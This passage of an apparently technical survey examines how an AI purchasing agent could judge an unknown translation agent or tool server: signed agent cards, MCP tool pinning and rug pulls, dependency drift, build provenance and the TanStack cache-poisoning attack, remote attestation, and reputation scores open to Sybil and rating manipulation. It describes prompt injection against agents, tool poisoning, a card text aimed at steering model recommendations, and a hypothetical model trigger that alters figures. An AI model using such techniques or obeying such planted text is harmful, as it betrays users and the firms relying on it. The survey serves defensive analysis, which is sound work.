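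Zou and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot advertise capabilities it does not possess. This holds for access, since the translation agent can't claim the glossary unless the glossary company has let it in, but not for quality. The company itself writes the entry for capabilities provided, and none of the four checks would reveal a glossary full of mistakes. The interface hash covers only the form of the inputs and outputs, so the company could rewrite the program behind them without changing the hash. Manifests for skills, which run on the agent's own side, contain a hash of the code itself.

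InterSAGE is a design from August 2026, with proofs, performance measurements and tests against attackers to follow in later papers. It also depends on a registry that many parties would have to join and trust, and its designers say a compromise of that registry would be catastrophic.

### A valid signature on a false claim

Two reviewers independently labelled the 310 cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected, and both judged one card, from emc2ai.io, to be malicious. Its otherwise ordinary marketing text included the statement that for certain cryptocurrency services "Einstein should be the top recommendation". Einstein is the operator's own product, and the statement was probably aimed at the language models that choose among agents. If the operator had signed the card, the signature would have been valid.

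A signature is evidence that the holder of a particular key made a claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claim is true or that the signer is honest. The translation agent's card advertises legal translation, and its operator could sign that line without ever having employed a lawyer. If the firm kept the signed card, the operator would find it hard to deny making the claim in a later dispute, but that helps only if the firm can find the operator.

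The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed all sixteen versions, including the one that copied users' emails. A signature would have protected only users who checked whether the key belonged to Postmark. So signatures are most useful when the user already has reason to trust the name behind the key. If nobody at the firm has heard of a translation service, a signature mainly shows that next month's manifest comes from the same party as today's.

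### Pinning and renewed approval

An agent can pin a tool server's definitions as well as its files. It saves a hash of each tool's name, description and input format, and compares new hashes with the saved ones whenever the server lists its tools. If a hash differs, the agent stops using that tool until the user, or a policy the user has set, approves the new definition. This also works for remote servers, but it detects changes only in the definitions they advertise.

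Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose building such checks into MCP. The provider would sign each tool definition together with a version number and the permissions the tool needs, and would have to issue a new version for every change. The user's software first checks the signature and rejects the tool if it fails. It then looks up the definition that the user last approved:

- If the tool is new, or its version number is higher than the approved one, the software asks for approval.
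- If the version number is the same but the hash differs, it records possible tampering and asks again.
- If the version number is lower, a policy decides whether to allow, warn or block. Attackers sometimes bring back an old version because it has a known flaw.

After approval, the software stores the new version number, hash and permissions. Bhatt and colleagues have published demonstration code, but ETDI is an extension that each provider and client would have to adopt.

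The ETDI paper gives an example of a rug pull that ETDI itself might not catch. A user approves a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper each day. Weeks later, the operator alters the program so that it also searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads what it finds, while the version number stays at 1.0. ETDI would catch this if the tool's definition or interface had changed, but the operator does not need to change either, because the tool can still accept the same inputs and return the same wallpaper. ETDI requires a new version for any change in what a tool does, but a dishonest operator can ignore that rule without the user's software detecting it.

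Some catalogues already require new approval when code changes. Docker pins each server in its MCP catalogue to an exact version of its source code. When someone proposes moving a server to newer code, two AI coding agents examine the changes and label the risks, and a person makes the final decision, so users don't have to review the changes themselves. According to Dhamsania, Microsoft recommends that companies pin tool definitions in a central registry, so that an alert goes out when one changes.

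### How often tool servers change

Asking users to renew their approval when a service changes is practical only if changes are rare enough that users keep reading the requests. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often services change, using all 21,643 servers listed in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of these, 8,900 had more than one published version. Kraishan compared each version with the previous one on the three things the registry records: the server's description, packages and remote addresses.

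| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change to description, packages or addresses | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| Description reworded | 36.4% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

In a silent change, the meaning or destination changes while every identifier stays the same. The definition counts every rewritten description, including a corrected typo. About 90% of the servers with a silent change had reworded their description at least once, so most of the 40.6% may reflect harmless editing.

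For the 370 servers that moved to a different host, an agent that looks up the same name would now send its data to another machine, and MCP has no way to notify users who installed the server earlier. Kraishan does not claim that any of these moves were malicious and expects that most were routine hosting changes, but a hostile takeover would look the same in the registry.

The study found 441 changes of host among 8,900 servers over the registry's eleven-month history, so an agent could stop and ask its user about every one without bothering them much. Asking about every new description would be far more tiresome, so the agent could compare the old text with the new and ask only if the new version mentions credentials, other tools or a different destination for data. A hostile operator could word a change to get past this filter, but the user would have fewer requests to read.

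Of the servers that changed at all, half did so on the day they first appeared. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation is typically out of date the same day, which seems too strong. Many developers fix mistakes in the first hours after a release, and a user who installs the server months later isn't affected by those fixes. The early changes are a good reason to be wary of a review done on release day.

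None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains tool definitions, which include the list of tools and the descriptions that the model reads when it chooses among them. An operator can rewrite those descriptions, or change what the tools do, without leaving a trace in the registry, so the census understates how much servers change. The agent also has to record tool definitions itself, because it can't look up the old ones later.

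### Silent changes and weak security

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of weakness. Among the 6,699 with several versions, servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a severe finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). The odds are the number of servers with such a finding divided by the number without one. This association looks useful to an agent, which can see some silent changes in the registry without reading any code.

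The link is a correlation, and it may have innocent explanations. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both. Size and activity may also contribute, since a server with many versions has had more chances to change, and a large one gives the scanner more code to flag. The study found that larger code bases had much higher odds of a severe finding, but the 2.96 figure is not adjusted for size.

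The scanner was also often wrong. Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand, with equal numbers from seven kinds of weakness, and judged 56% to be real. The rate ranged from 93% for dependencies without a fixed version to 17% for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands through a tool's input. For the most common severe weakness, settings that leave a server open to the network without a login, the rate was 71%. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated share of scanned servers with a severe weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. The corrected figure is approximate because one person did all the labelling.

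These weaknesses are mostly mistakes and are little evidence of whether an operator is honest. The scanner found no tool poisoning, although it could recognise only undisguised instructions. Silent changes are therefore a reason to inspect a server more closely, but weak grounds for rejecting it. Popularity was even less informative, since a server's number of GitHub stars did not correlate with its number of findings.

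### New dependencies under a pinned version

A user who pins a server to one release may still not get the same software each time. A package usually depends on dozens of others, and its developer often specifies these only loosely, for example as any version above 2.0. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports what the security company Corelight found in its own lab. A tool server that an administrator had pinned to one release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles cryptography.

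The cause was the launcher, a program that downloads and starts the server from one line of configuration. The server's developers had supplied a lockfile, but the launcher ignored it. Whenever it rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whatever dependency versions were then current on PyPI. The administrator changed nothing, and the server's version number stayed the same.

The rebuilds happened about every two days. If an attack on one of the dependencies had lasted 100 minutes, roughly as long as the infected keyv release was available, it would have had about a 3.5% chance of coinciding with a rebuild. That is a small risk for one machine and one attack, but it adds up across many machines. The rebuilds also cancel the main benefit of pinning, that a user who does nothing should be safe from new releases.

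Corelight then reviewed 35 tool servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at each installation or build. The 35 are not a random sample, but they include servers that vendors offered to customers.

Corelight used a stricter method to freeze five servers. It fixed the exact source code, installed everything once from a lockfile with hashes, started the program directly and switched off update checks. Over two weeks it started the servers 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list every time. However, when Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than those the launcher would have fetched, and some of these mattered for security. James Lagermann, who ran the tests, checks the servers he maintains for known flaws every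 night and updates any affected server the next morning.

The purchasing agent could freeze the translation package in the same way if its operator supplies a lockfile or the agent makes one at the first installation. Somebody at the firm would then have to keep the lockfile up to date, which is a lot of work for one contract. The remote version needs no such upkeep. The agent can pin the service operator's key, the host and the tool definitions, but the service operator can still replace the program without changing any of the three.

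## Attestation of where code was built and what is running

The purchasing agent could use a signature on the translation package to check who released it, but not what went into it. Build provenance, the signed record of source code and build process that the first ChainDrop packages carried, provides some of that missing information for software the firm installs. The nearest equivalent for the remote version of the service is remote attestation, a hardware-signed report of which software a distant machine is running.

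### From source code to installed package

Developers used to build a package on their own computer and upload it with a stored password. Nothing tied the upload to the public source code, so the event-stream attacker could publish code that wasn't in the source. If the translation server's operator keeps the source on GitHub and publishes on npm through the newer method, trusted publishing, a release goes through six steps.

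1. The developer tells npm which repository and which workflow may publish the package. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists commands for a build service to run. The build service here is GitHub Actions, which runs them on GitHub's machines.
2. When the developer starts a release, GitHub Actions copies the source onto a temporary machine and builds the package. It also issues an identity token, a short statement signed by GitHub that names the repository, the workflow and the exact version of the source.
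3. The workflow creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and a token to Sigstore, a free public signing service. Sigstore checks GitHub's signature and issues a certificate linking the key to that workflow. The certificate expires within minutes, so there is no long-lived signing key to steal.
4. The workflow writes the build record, which contains the package's hash, the repository, the source version and the name of the build service. It signs the record and discards the private key. An entry in Sigstore's public log fixes the time of signing, and nobody can quietly alter the log later.
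5. npm accepts an identity token in place of a password. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, explains that npm exchanges it for a publishing credential that also expires within minutes.
6. The user's software downloads the package, computes its hash and compares that with the build record. It checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and then whether the record names the repository the user expected.

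An npm command does the cryptographic part of the last step, but the user has to specify what to expect. npm has offered trusted publishing to everyone since July 2025, and GitHub lists PyPI, NuGet, RubyGems and Crates among the other registries that support it.

This arrangement makes some older attacks harder. The person who copied Postmark's tool server could not have produced a build record naming Postmark's repository. A thief with only an npm password can't produce a record from the real project either, so an agent should be suspicious when a package that always had provenance suddenly lacks it. The purchasing agent doesn't know which repository to expect for an unknown translation server, but it can still read the source named in the record and have good reason to think the package came from it.

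### The SLSA levels

How far an agent can trust a build record depends on who could have interfered with the build. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specification grades builds by how well they are protected against such interference.

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, which need not be signed | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong version of the source |
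| 2 | A hosted build service that produces and signs the record | An outsider who claims that a package came from someone else's repository |
| 3 | Also isolation: builds cannot influence one another or reach the signing key | Hostile code in one build that tries to corrupt another or forge a record |

According to SLSA, a user at level 2 relies on each developer to keep hostile code out of the build, because anyone who can influence the build can also influence what gets signed. At level 3, the user relies instead on the build service to keep builds separate, even if one of them runs hostile code. npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2.

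### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages through the project's own release process. The attacker did not steal any maintainer's npm password, according to TanStack's *Postmortem* (Tanner Linsley, 2026).

The attacker got in through a pull request, the usual way for an outsider to propose a change, which involves copying the repository, editing the copy and asking the maintainers to merge the edits. TanStack had a workflow that built the outsider's code to measure how each proposal would affect the size of its packages. GitHub can hold a newcomer's workflows until a maintainer approves them, but the size check used a trigger called pull_request_target, which skips the approval and runs the workflow in the security context of the main repository.

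The pull request appeared at 10:49 UTC under the title "WIP: simplify history build". At 11:11 the attacker added a file of about 30,000 lines, which the size check ran. The code could not publish anything from there, so it tampered with the build cache, which stores downloaded packages so that later builds don't have to fetch them again. The workflow's developer had meant to give the size check read-only permissions, but those don't control access to the cache, which the size check shared with the release workflow. At 11:29 the size check saved 1.1 gigabytes of poisoned cache under the exact name that the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request and closed it.

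Almost eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache, and the attacker's programs ran during the build. They searched the memory of the process running the workflow, extracted its identity token and used it to publish directly to npm. TanStack's tests failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the attacker's programs were already publishing the malicious packages. Another merge a minute after the first set off the same sequence, and by 19:26 each of the 42 packages had two malicious versions.

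Installing any of them ran a program that collected cloud, GitHub and SSH credentials. The program also spread through the victim's own packages, as Shai-Hulud had, according to the public security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). The worm eventually reached more than 170 packages, some under the names of Mistral AI and UiPath. Another victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intruders got into the company's GitHub environment but not into customers' production systems.

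An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50, roughly half an hour after the first malicious release. TanStack had no alarm of its own. It could not delete most of the malicious versions, because npm does not let maintainers remove a package that others depend on, and waiting for npm's staff added hours. Linsley thinks it was lucky that the tests failed, because the failures made the attack conspicuous, and that a more careful attacker could have kept publishing for hours.

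The malicious packages all carried build records with valid signatures. The records correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch as the place where the build had run.

### Did provenance fail?

Many people concluded that it had, and several reports added that the packages carried valid attestations at SLSA's level 3. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but that the build service behind them did not meet level 3. At that level, a build service must prevent a build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, reaching the service's secrets, or affecting later builds. The TanStack attack did all three. A build service that met the requirements would have stopped the attack by blocking the poisoned cache.

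This is a correct reading of the specification, but it is less useful to somebody deciding whether to install a package. A user who had required level 3 that day would have rejected the infected TanStack packages, but also the genuine ones and probably most of npm. Developers can reach level 3 on GitHub by running their builds through a shared workflow that they don't write themselves. That moves the trust to whoever controls the shared workflow, as SLSA acknowledges.

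The reply also concedes that level 3 does not cover the unsafe trigger that let the attacker in, or malicious code in the source itself. An isolated build service builds whatever source it receives. ChainDrop's attacker changed keyv's source before the build, so a build under the strictest isolation would have produced the same infected package with an even more trustworthy record.

Two further checks would have caught the TanStack compromise. SLSA points out that both workflow runs failed even though packages appeared on npm while they ran, and that an alert on this combination could have fired within minutes. Standard verification tools don't check for this combination, and an attacker who avoids breaking the tests would not trigger the alert. An independent rebuild is harder to evade. If a project's builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives an identical package,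 someone else can build the source on separate machines and compare the results. The rebuilt TanStack packages would have differed from the published ones because the malware was in the cache and not in TanStack's source. A rebuild would not have caught keyv, because the rebuilt and published packages would have matched.

It would be impractical for most users to repeat all these checks for every dependency, so SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier run them and publish one signed summary. An agent could check that summary quickly, but it would need a reason to trust the verifier.

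GitHub has since blocked much of the route that TanStack's attacker used. In June, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (GitHub, 2026) announced that workflows started by outsiders could no longer write to the shared cache in the way the attack required. In July, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) described a wider set of changes. Workflows no longer fetch an outsider's code under the most commonly abused triggers unless developers ask for it (InfoQ, 2026), and npm makes an important account read-only for 72 hours after its email address changes. *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (GitHub, 2026) then announced that the pull_request_target trigger would stop working in public repositories unless a policy allowed it, a change first planned for 2 November.

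### Later attacks with valid provenance

These changes make it harder for outsiders to get code into a build, but an attacker can bypass them with a stolen account. On 1 June 2026 an attacker used a maintainer's account to release infected versions of more than 30 Red Hat packages. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how the attacker put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches, which are side copies of the source within the same repository. Red Hat protected its main branch, but the attacker didn't need to change it. npm accepted the packages, which had valid provenance.

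In August, somebody published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a tool that writes code for web applications. All ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The project had a workflow that published trial versions of proposed changes when someone commented on them. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* reports that any GitHub user could start the workflow, which ran the outsider's code and had permission to request publishing tokens. GitHub's July changes evidently did not stop this workflow.

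The September case involved dforge-mcp, an MCP tool server on npm. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an analysis of it by the security company CloudSEK. On 9 September an intruder used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes. The intruder changed three lines so that any change to the main branch would start a release, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without anyone's approval. The first malicious version was broken, but the next one worked and was the latest version for about 36 minutes. Its malware ran when an agent started the server, not during installation. CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm and described every step as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key".

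| Attack in 2026 | What the attacker used | Would level 3 isolation have stopped it? | Clue available to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May | A pull request and a shared cache | Yes | Releases from a workflow run that failed |
| Red Hat, June | A maintainer's account | No | Releases from temporary branches |
| ChainDrop's first packages, August | A maintainer's account | No | New files and an altered settings file |
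| OpenAPI React Query Codegen, August | A pull request and a comment | Probably not | A release from code that nobody had merged |
| dforge-mcp, September | A maintainer's account | No | A release workflow rewritten minutes earlier |

The table suggests that comparing a release's provenance record with those of earlier releases is more useful than checking whether it is valid. An agent can stop if the repository, workflow or branch has changed. It could also follow the link to the source and look for recent edits to the release workflow. These checks would have raised a question about Red Hat's packages and dforge-mcp, but would not have exposed the infected keyv, whose record looked normal.

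### A repository name that anyone could take

Until recently, npm identified a repository by name when checking whether it could publish a package through trusted publishing. GitHub also gives each repository and owner a permanent number and includes both in its identity tokens, but npm didn't check them. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, its old name could become available. Anyone who then registered that name and added a workflow file with the right filename could publish the package.

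Zorz reports that researchers at Bloom Security carried out the whole attack on their own package. They counted more than 1,500 exposed npm packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. A release made this way would carry valid provenance naming the attacker's repository, which has the same name as the maintainer's former repository, so a user who compared only names would not notice the difference. The expired domains behind listed tool servers posed much the same danger.

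Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. An unused publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties the package to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether the fix covers packages already published under the old rule. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

Bloom estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, adds that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. The package was open to takeover, but Adebayo does not report that it contained malware. Bloom sells protection against such installations.

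### How remote attestation works

Build provenance describes a file, but the operator of a remote server can run different code from what they published. Remote attestation is meant to rule this out by using a processor that measures what it loads and signs the result with a key the machine's owner cannot extract. Some processors can also encrypt a running program's memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. Engineers call this protected area a trusted execution environment.

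The purchasing agent, or a service working for it, acts as the verifier. A simplified exchange runs as follows.

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number n. Without it, the operator could replay an old report from a time when the machine ran honest software.

2. The hardware reports a measurement of the software it loaded. In one common scheme it starts from m₀ = 0 and, as each component cᵢ loads, computes

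 mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

 where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The final value m depends on every component and on their order, and software that loads later cannot undo the earlier steps.

3. The hardware signs the measurement together with the random number and the public key k that the program uses for its encrypted connection:

 report = Sign(hardware key, m ‖ n ‖ k)

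4. The verifier checks the signature, using a certificate from the hardware's manufacturer, and confirms that n is the number it sent. It compares m with a known-good value.

5. The verifier sends the contract only over a connection secured with k. If the report did not include k, the operator could pass the challenge to an honest machine and read the contract on another.

If the translation program's source is public and its builds are reproducible, an independent party can build it and compute the known-good measurement. A report that matches this measurement connects the running program to source code that people can read.

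This could be very useful for the contract, because the firm might otherwise never learn of a leak, and few other checks provide evidence about what happens to data after it leaves the firm. If someone has read the source and confirmed that the program neither stores data nor sends it elsewhere, a matching report would be good evidence that the service works that way on the operator's machine.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

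A measurement is a string of characters, and matching it with a known-good value is useful only if someone knows what the measured code does. An operator can truthfully attest a program that copies every contract to a competitor. Even honest reviewers can miss things in a large program, and they have to start the review again after each update, because any update changes the measurement.

The program's behaviour may also depend on things that the hardware doesn't measure. A small translation server is probably little more than a few hundred lines of code that send the text to a larger company's model. Attestation can verify those lines, but the contract still goes to a machine that has not been attested. The hardware also doesn't measure settings or instructions that the program downloads after it starts. And because it measures software as it loads, a report can't rule out that an attacker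 later took over the running program through a flaw in it.

Researchers have also published physical attacks on this kind of hardware, and the operator whose honesty is in question is often best placed to carry them out.

### Attesting an agent's model, tools and instructions

The translation agent the firm found raises a further problem, because its program may be a thin layer around a language model. The agent's behavior depends heavily on which model it uses, which tools it can call, and its system prompt (the standing instructions its operator gives the model). A measurement of the program alone could miss a change to any of these.

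*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a system that checks all three. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which issues identity tokens to its agents. A token can include the agent's approved model, its list of tools and a hash of its system prompt. Every request the agent sends to another organisation must include a signed report of what the agent is running, which the receiver compares with the token. In October 2026 Nguyen and Husain looked through several open-source tools for governing agents and found none that let another organisation make this check.

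They tested the idea in a simulation of eight organisations, with attacks on two of them. They ran the agents on five different language models and tried 14 kinds of attack, mostly with 75 trials each. The table shows the share of trials in which the attack failed, before and after they added the attestation checks to the system's identity checks.

| Attack | Without attestation | With attestation |
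|---|---|---|
| Secretly replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
| Adding a hidden instruction to the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Hiding an instruction in data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

The perfect scores mainly confirm that the checks work when the information they receive is truthful. The whole simulation ran in a single process on one computer, where an ordinary comparison of the running model with the approved one will detect any difference. The simulation did not test the hard part of remote attestation, which is obtaining truthful information from a machine that someone else controls, and no hardware signed anything. Nguyen and Husain also released a separate software package that uses signed reports, but the agent's own host computer produces them. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host could falsify its report.

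The figure for a replaced model was 0% because the substitute did the job and nothing in the agent's behavior exposed the change. An operator could likewise advertise an expensive model and use a cheap one for most pages, and the firm could not easily tell from a few samples.

ATI would not help the purchasing agent much in its present form. The organisation that receives a request checks the agent that sent it, so the translation company would learn about the firm's agent. The company could send the same kind of report in return. The two organisations must also exchange their authorities' public keys before the first request, which strangers have not done. The approved values come from the operator's own authority, so a match is evidence that nobody has altered the agent since its operator approved it. This is useful against an intruder or a disloyal employee, but not against a dishonest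 operator, who would approve a dishonest agent.

### The same model can behave differently

Suppose the hardware were perfect and the translation agent proved exactly which model and system prompt it uses. Its answer would still depend on more than these. In rough notation,

answer = f(w, s, c, r)

where w is the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), s is the system prompt, c is everything else in the context, and r is the randomness in how the model picks its words. Attestation can fix w and s. The context c changes with each request, and any part of it can contain an injected instruction.

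In ATI's trials, instructions hidden in data still succeeded about half the time, even with the model, tools and prompt all confirmed. Two of the five models never resisted the hidden instruction, while another resisted it 93% of the time. Knowing which model an agent uses is therefore informative if someone has tested that model. The five tested here are small or old, and current models may do better.

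An expert can read the source code of conventional software and work out what it will do with most inputs, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. A model could translate contracts normally until a particular phrase appears and then alter a figure, and the hash of its weights would not change. Confidence in a model's behavior therefore has to come from testing it. Attestation adds a reason to believe that the tested model is the one now handling the contract.

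A hash of the model's weights is often unavailable because many agents call a model that another company hosts. Their operators never have the weights and can report only the model's name. A full check would also need an attestation from the hosting company.

### Proofs of computation

An operator can use cryptography to prove which model it ran, without trusted hardware. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that this model produced the answer from the given input. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the weights. Nguyen and Husain discuss a related design, BAID, which uses such proofs to establish which program an agent is running.

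Producing the proof usually takes thousands of times more computation than the task itself, or more, and a large language model already performs billions of operations for each word. That may be acceptable for a small model whose output decides a large payment, but a service that charges by the page could not do it for every contract. The proof also covers only how the answer was computed, so it would not stop the operator from keeping a copy of the text. To keep the text confidential, the firm would still need protected hardware or would have to send less of it.

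## Reputation scores and what it costs to fake them

The evidence so far doesn't show whether the translation agent gave its earlier customers good translations or kept their secrets. Those customers may know, and a reputation system collects and publishes their reports. To use the resulting score, the purchasing agent has to know how the system calculated it from the reports and what it would have cost to fake them.

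### From reports to a score

Suppose the translation agent has three good reports and no bad ones, while a rival has 95 good and 5 bad. On a plain average the translation agent wins by 100% to 95%, although three reports are very little to go on. The beta reputation estimate corrects for this by adding one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad report to every record. For r good reports and s bad ones,

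score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

The translation agent now scores 4/5 = 0.80 and the rival 96/102 = 0.94. A service with no reports scores 1/2.

The formula treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first. Each report then makes some rates more likely and others less likely, and the score is the average of the resulting distribution, called a beta distribution. The width of the distribution also matters, because after three good reports there is still a 5% chance that the translation agent's true success rate is below 47%. The calculation is valid only if the reports are honest and independent.

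A score of 1/2 could belong to a service that nobody has tried or to one with fifty good reports and fifty bad ones, so a system should also publish its confidence in each score. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, called Cairn, in which agents look up a service before using it and rate it afterwards. A report loses half its weight every three days, and when few reports remain, Cairn pulls the score towards 1/2. One report of the worst kind lowers a new service's score only from 0.50 to 0.458. Discounting old reports quickly suits services that change without notice, but a bad service's score also drifts back towards 1/2 once agents stop using it, and an agent has to have a bad experience before the score falls again.

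Chard and colleagues tested the Cairn reputation system in simulations with dishonest raters. The scores were accurate while honest raters were in the majority. When there were almost as many slanderers, who gave everyone else the lowest rating, as honest raters, Cairn marked nearly all the honest agents as bad. Detection also depended on how agents used the scores. When agents chose partners at random, Cairn identified almost every agent that always gave wrong answers. When they dealt only with agents that already had a passable score and some evidence behind it, Cairn identified almost none, because nobody tried the others or reported on them. If every buyer insists on a good record, newcomers can't build one and bad services go undetected.

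Most reputation systems have had too few raters. Cairn addresses this with an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code that has a small language model automatically rate each tool call from an excerpt of its result. This should catch a search tool that returns nothing, but it would not catch a translator who sold the contract they were given to translate, because the sale would not show up in the translation.

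### Weighting reports by the reporter's standing

A simple count gives every reporter the same influence, so it is open to a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many false identities to pose as many independent ones. EigenTrust, an algorithm that researchers designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to reporters who are themselves well regarded. Their standing depends in turn on the people who vouch for them, so the algorithm has to calculate everyone's standing together:

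tⱼ = (1 − a) Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + a·pⱼ

Here tⱼ is the standing of participant j, and cᵢⱼ is the share of its trust that i gives to j, based on their past dealings. The term pⱼ is j's share of a fixed starting trust, which goes only to a few participants chosen in advance, and the weight a sets how much that starting trust counts. The software begins with rough standings and repeats the calculation until they stop changing.

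A ring of a thousand false identities that praise only one another has zero total standing if no outsider trusts any member and no member is a starting participant. If outsiders direct trust x into the ring, summing the equation over its members gives a total standing of S = (1 − a)(S + x), so S = x(1 − a)/a, or 5.7x when a = 0.15. Adding members doesn't raise this total, but keeping all the ring's trust inside it does, so one careless client can do more damage than its own share of trust would suggest.

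The protection depends on the starting participants, and a better formula cannot replace them. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) cites a 2005 proof that no symmetric reputation system, meaning one that treats all identities alike, can withstand Sybil attacks. An attacker could build a complete copy of the network out of false identities, and a rule based only on who had rated whom would score the copy as highly as the original. Somebody therefore has to decide whom to trust at the start. In a company network, the administrator can do it. The translation firm knows nobody in the market for translation agents, so it would have to adopt someone else's list.

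Newer reputation schemes add further signals. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) keeps a separate reputation for each subject and counts a paid task three times as much as an unpaid one. In a test with only 50 agents, two of them malicious, Sybil attacks and similar tricks reduced the accuracy of its recommendations by at most four percentage points. TrustFlow also gives agents some initial reputation for material they publish about themselves, which a patient attacker could supply.

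### References from past clients

The translation agent may have satisfied clients whom the purchasing agent can't find. FIRE, a trust model that Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt published in 2006, lets the translation agent supply those clients' ratings itself. The model combines a buyer's own experience, reports from other buyers, rules about roles (such as trusting anyone who works for a known partner) and references. To create a reference, a client signs a rating after a job and gives it to the service, which stores it and shows it to prospective customers. The buyer doesn't need to search for past clients, so references are most useful when the service is new to the market.

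The service decides which references to show. A translation service that satisfies only half of its clients still has ten good references after twenty jobs, and it will show only those. Good references are therefore evidence that a service can do the work, but not of how often it does. A signature prevents the service from altering a rating, but the service can still invent the client. So the purchasing agent would learn much more from one reference by a law firm whose key it can verify than from fifty by strangers.

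### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 puts this kind of information on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read and nobody can secretly change. Its identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file with the agent's description and addresses. The reputation registry stores feedback, and the validation registry is meant for independent checks, such as having another party repeat the job. Each feedback record contains a number, up to two free-form tags and an optional link to a file with details such as proof of payment.

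An earlier draft by Ethereum limited scores to between 0 and 100 and let a client rate an agent only with that agent's signed permission. The deployed version dropped both rules, so anyone can rate an agent except its owner or operator. The permission rule would have kept out strangers, but let agents choose their reviewers. Ethereum conceded in the draft that false identities could still inflate the reputation of fake agents.

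*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains from their launch to 13 May 2026. The registries held 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records. It found no validation registry in use on any of the three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
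| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's average to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents are placeholders. Many of those with a usable description share the same text, and 49,187 of them use the same sentence about a trading agent. In a separate count of the Ethereum registry up to 9 June, OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95% of agents had no feedback from any client and that agents seldom rated one another. A purchasing agent that looked up an unfamiliar agent there would usually find no score.

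The study sets four conditions that an average of these records must meet before anyone can use it to decide whom to trust:

- The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few hostile reviewers cannot move the average as far as they like.
- Each rating comes from a real interaction that others can verify.
- Manipulating the average costs more than the attacker can gain by it.

The registry met none of them. Reviewers used the same number field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no checks and revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, the 19 records tagged "review" had a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, so their average is meaningless. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on one chain had almost no relation to scores on the other.

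### The price of a better average

The contract (the program on the blockchain that stores the ratings) accepts almost any number as a rating, positive or negative. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9. A competitor could bring that average down to zero for the cost of submitting one more record, with a value of about −155,000.

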